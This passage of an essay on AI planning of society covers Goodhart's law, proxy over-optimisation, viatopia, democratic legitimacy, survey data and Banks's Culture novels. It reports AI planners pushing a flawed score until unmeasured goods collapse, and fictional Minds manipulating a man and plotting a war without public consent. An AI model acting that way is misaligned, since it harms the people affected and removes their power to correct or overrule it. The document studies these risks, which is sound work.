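| Society | A | B (today's) | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
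| Score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Step-by-step reform takes people from B to A and then stops. E is much better, but they can reach it only through C and D, which are worse than what they have. If every step towards E were an improvement, they could get there by making one improvement after another, without knowing about E at all.

Gaus thought that people in B have a fair idea of life in A and C, because those societies resemble their own. E is unlike anything they know, so its score of 9 is little better than a guess. Anyone who leads them towards E is giving up a fairly safe gain for a very doubtful one. This objection would be much weaker if a superintelligence could forecast life in E reliably.

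Better forecasts would help less with disagreement. One person scores societies by their freedom and another by their piety, so they disagree about which society is best. They may not even agree on which societies are similar. Gaus believed that free people who reason well keep disagreeing like this, and that a society committed to one ideal has to treat many of them as obstacles. He wanted people with different ideals to share rules they could all live with, and to learn from one another's criticisms. An accurate forecast of E might even worsen the conflict, since the pious would know exactly what they were being asked to accept.

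Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no best society. People once disagreed about slavery, and one side was right. Gaus's preference for shared rules over a single ideal is also a judgement about which societies are better, though a much less detailed one that people can accept for different reasons.

### Pushing a measure too far

A planner can't maximise "a good society" directly, so it has to maximise a score, which is almost always a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government uses them for control. The simulated office building's score had this flaw, because it could be perfect even when every room was ten degrees too hot.

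Suppose people in a town divide ten hours a day between growing food and resting. Each hour of farming produces one unit of food, and their wellbeing is the units of food multiplied by the hours of rest. A planner scores the result only by the amount of food.

| Food (the planner's score) | Hours of rest | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the score makes people better off for the first five units and worse off after that. People are worst off in the town whose planner gets a perfect score.

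Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several things and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one thing means less of another. The planner tries to raise a score that leaves out at least one thing people care about. If it raises the score as high as it can go, everything the score leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. How bad this is depends on people's values. If no amount of food can make up for a total lack of rest, the harm has no limit.

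The theorem covers only planners that raise the score as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do much better if they keep updating the score, or if the planner has to take account of what the score leaves out. In the town, somebody would notice at around six units that everyone was exhausted, and add rest to the score. Updating the score works as long as people can still change it and the damage isn't yet permanent.

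Later work covers scores that are inaccurate but don't consistently leave anything out. For example, a planner might pick the highest-scoring of many plans, where each score is the plan's true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, as people's heights do, enormous ones are very rare. If true values also follow a bell curve of the same width, the winner among 1,000 plans is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the winner among a million is 3.4 better. But if errors are distributed like wealth, with a few gigantic ones, the winner of a very large search wins because of its error, and its true value is about average.

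Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied both cases in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers often penalise an AI for straying too far from its original behaviour, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem if errors can be gigantic. The scoring programs they tested seemed to make milder errors. Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that errors are unrelated to true value, and found that this didn't change the result for milder errors. Nobody knows which kind of error a score for a whole society would make.

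You could reply that all this is an argument against using bad scores rather than against aiming at the best society. A superintelligence might understand what people care about far better than any ministry does, and its score might leave out much less. This is a reasonable hope, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of possible moral errors suggests that people don't yet know everything that belongs in the score, so they couldn't easily check whether it was complete.

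A safer option is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 that an AI should consider the plans a cautious person might suggest and pick at random from the top-scoring 10%, instead of taking the best one. Even if the score misses some harms, the expected harm is then at most ten times what it would be if the AI picked at random from all the person's suggestions. This gives people a reason to settle for a good enough plan that doesn't depend on anyone's limited brainpower. The limit may still be too loose where catastrophe is possible, because it allows a small chance of catastrophe to become ten times larger.

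### Viatopia

In his January 2026 essay, MacAskill proposes a goal between designing an ideal society and only fixing current problems. He calls it viatopia, a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks people can work out what would put society in a good position before they know where it should go, just as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still know that a good education will help.

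He adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win over time, though this list is provisional.

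Viatopia, unlike utopia, doesn't require anyone to describe the final society. MacAskill expects that any utopia we designed today would look abhorrent to wiser descendants, as many past ones look to us. Viatopia also differs from Popper's approach because it gives reformers a direction. Someone who focused only on urgent problems might rush to develop AI that could cure diseases, whereas a viatopian would also ask whether the rush left society less able to make good decisions later. Charbel Raphael suggests combining all three, with small societies that test different visions, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. The shared culture would be the hardest part to create, because shared values usually come from history rather than design.

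Aiming for viatopia still requires some ranking of outcomes. A path that gives a society more wealth and less risk than another is clearly better, but if it gives more of both, somebody has to decide how much risk the wealth is worth, and that depends on what the wealth is for. MacAskill also wants a viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, which could make it harder to keep options open if those institutions have a flaw.

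The primary goods are not neutral either. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some religious and conservative views, technological progress may keep eroding the ways of life that matter most. They write that "there is often no safe option" that most reasonable moral views would accept. Still, ranking a few broad conditions is much easier than ranking whole futures, and people who want very different futures could agree to rank avoiding nuclear war near the top.

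### Who has the right to decide?

Voters might have a claim to govern themselves even if a superintelligence would govern better than any elected government by standards they accept.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor may be right that you need an operation, but still needs your consent. Similarly, a colonial government could build better hospitals than the local people would have built and still wrong them by ruling them.

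The comparison with a doctor is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies, while voters also decide for other people. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent government. If Hill's voters choose a food policy that leaves River hungry, River has a complaint, and Hill's right to vote is not an adequate reply. The strength of the comparison therefore depends largely on whether the right to vote is more like the right to control your own body or a licence to fly a plane full of passengers.

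The claim to self-government seems strongest when people's values conflict, because greater intelligence can't settle whose wishes should win. *AI + Democracy*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that one purpose of democracy is to find a fair and legitimate way to decide in such cases. By contrast, few people would feel they had lost self-government if software chose lorry routes.

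Voters could also hand decisions to an AI and keep the right to take them back. This answers much of the objection if they could actually use that right. If for fifty years only the AI had known how to run the hospitals, voters could hardly dismiss it without closing them.

Legitimacy also depends on whether people who lose a decision accept it as fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected people's personal experiences of the issues, and an interactive display showed these alongside the predicted support for each policy. Using the display made the decisions seem more legitimate and increased trust. That is encouraging if the decisions are good, but a similar display might also lead people to accept bad ones.

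### Would people accept it?

Pew Research Center (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025), YouGov (2026) and the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, have all asked similar questions. Words in quotation marks come from the surveys, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | About 5,000 US adults | What role should AI play in "making decisions about how to govern the country"? | None 60%, small or big 27% |
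| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | How much do you trust AI to "make ethical decisions"? | A great deal or a fair amount 23%, not much or not at all 64% |
| YouGov, same survey | A random part of the sample | How good is AI at "writing legislation", compared with professionals? | Better 12%, worse 47% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | How would you most like community decisions to be made? | I decide with AI's help 49.7%, a human decides for me 8.4%, AI decides for me 3.7% |
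| Collective Intelligence Project, same round | Same sample | If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | Never 65.8% |

The last question comes closest to testing Estlund's point, because people answering it had to assume that AI decides better. In the same round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Since only 3.7% most wanted AI to decide for them, about a third of participants seem to have thought AI could do better than their representatives and still preferred another arrangement. But the project recruited people online and 67% were under 35, so the results don't represent the world's population.

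Reports on the project's earlier rounds can give a different impression. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says that the public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions for them, though only a minority did so in one of those rounds (nearly 38%, according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*).

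People object less when AI shares decisions with humans. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment in which people saw fully automated decisions by public bodies as illegitimate, but were more willing to accept AI that supported human officials. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also notes that support for an "AI mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, fell in later elections.

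These attitudes could change. In an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, some had a human manager and others an "AI boss". According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), the experience had little effect on their views about AI in government, but factual information about the technology had a significant effect. Familiarity may not bring acceptance either, since *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that people had become less willing to let AI make decisions on matters such as loans, medical diagnoses and releasing prisoners. All of these surveys are about AI that people know or can easily imagine. People might answer differently after living for ten years beside a superintelligence that was nearly always right.

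### Banks's Culture

The fullest picture of benevolent machine planning is in the Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published from 1987 to 2012. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy, in which AIs called Minds run the ships and the enormous artificial worlds where most people live. Nobody needs money or has to work. People live for centuries, change their bodies as they like, and mostly enjoy themselves. In his 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks said he believed a planned economy could be more productive and more morally desirable than one left to the market.

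Banks considered several problems that real planners face. The Minds could read people's thoughts but find it disgusting to do so without permission, so they plan without information they could easily take. Some things are also still scarce. In *Look to Windward*, so many people want to attend a concert that they trade favours for seats, much as Parson would expect. Minds also make mistakes, and in the same novel their interference in another society helps cause a civil war that kills billions.

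The Culture easily counts as a well-organised society, and it resembles common-sense utopia. A strict optimiser might complain that the Culture leaves most planets wild when it could fill them with happy people.

The more common objection to the Culture is that its humans are free to do almost anything except decide where their civilisation is going, which makes them look rather like well-loved pets. In *The Player of Games*, the Culture manipulates a man into helping to bring down a foreign empire, and he doesn't understand his part in the plan until it is over. In *Excession*, a group of Minds plots to start a war without asking the public.

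Banks gave the Culture's citizens some formal power. Anyone can call a referendum, every citizen has a vote, and groups that dislike the result can leave, as one did over a major war. A defender of the Culture can add that most people today have little influence over their society either. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth survey round, 45.8% of respondents felt their opinion mattered only a little or not at all in the place where they most wanted it to count.

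Human rulers depend on soldiers, taxpayers and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Similarly, people in the DeepMind pool game kept their shares partly because the planner needed what they returned. The Minds in Banks's Culture novels don't need anything from anyone, and would barely notice if all the humans went on strike. The humans therefore depend on the Minds continuing to care about them, which Banks could stipulate because he was writing fiction.
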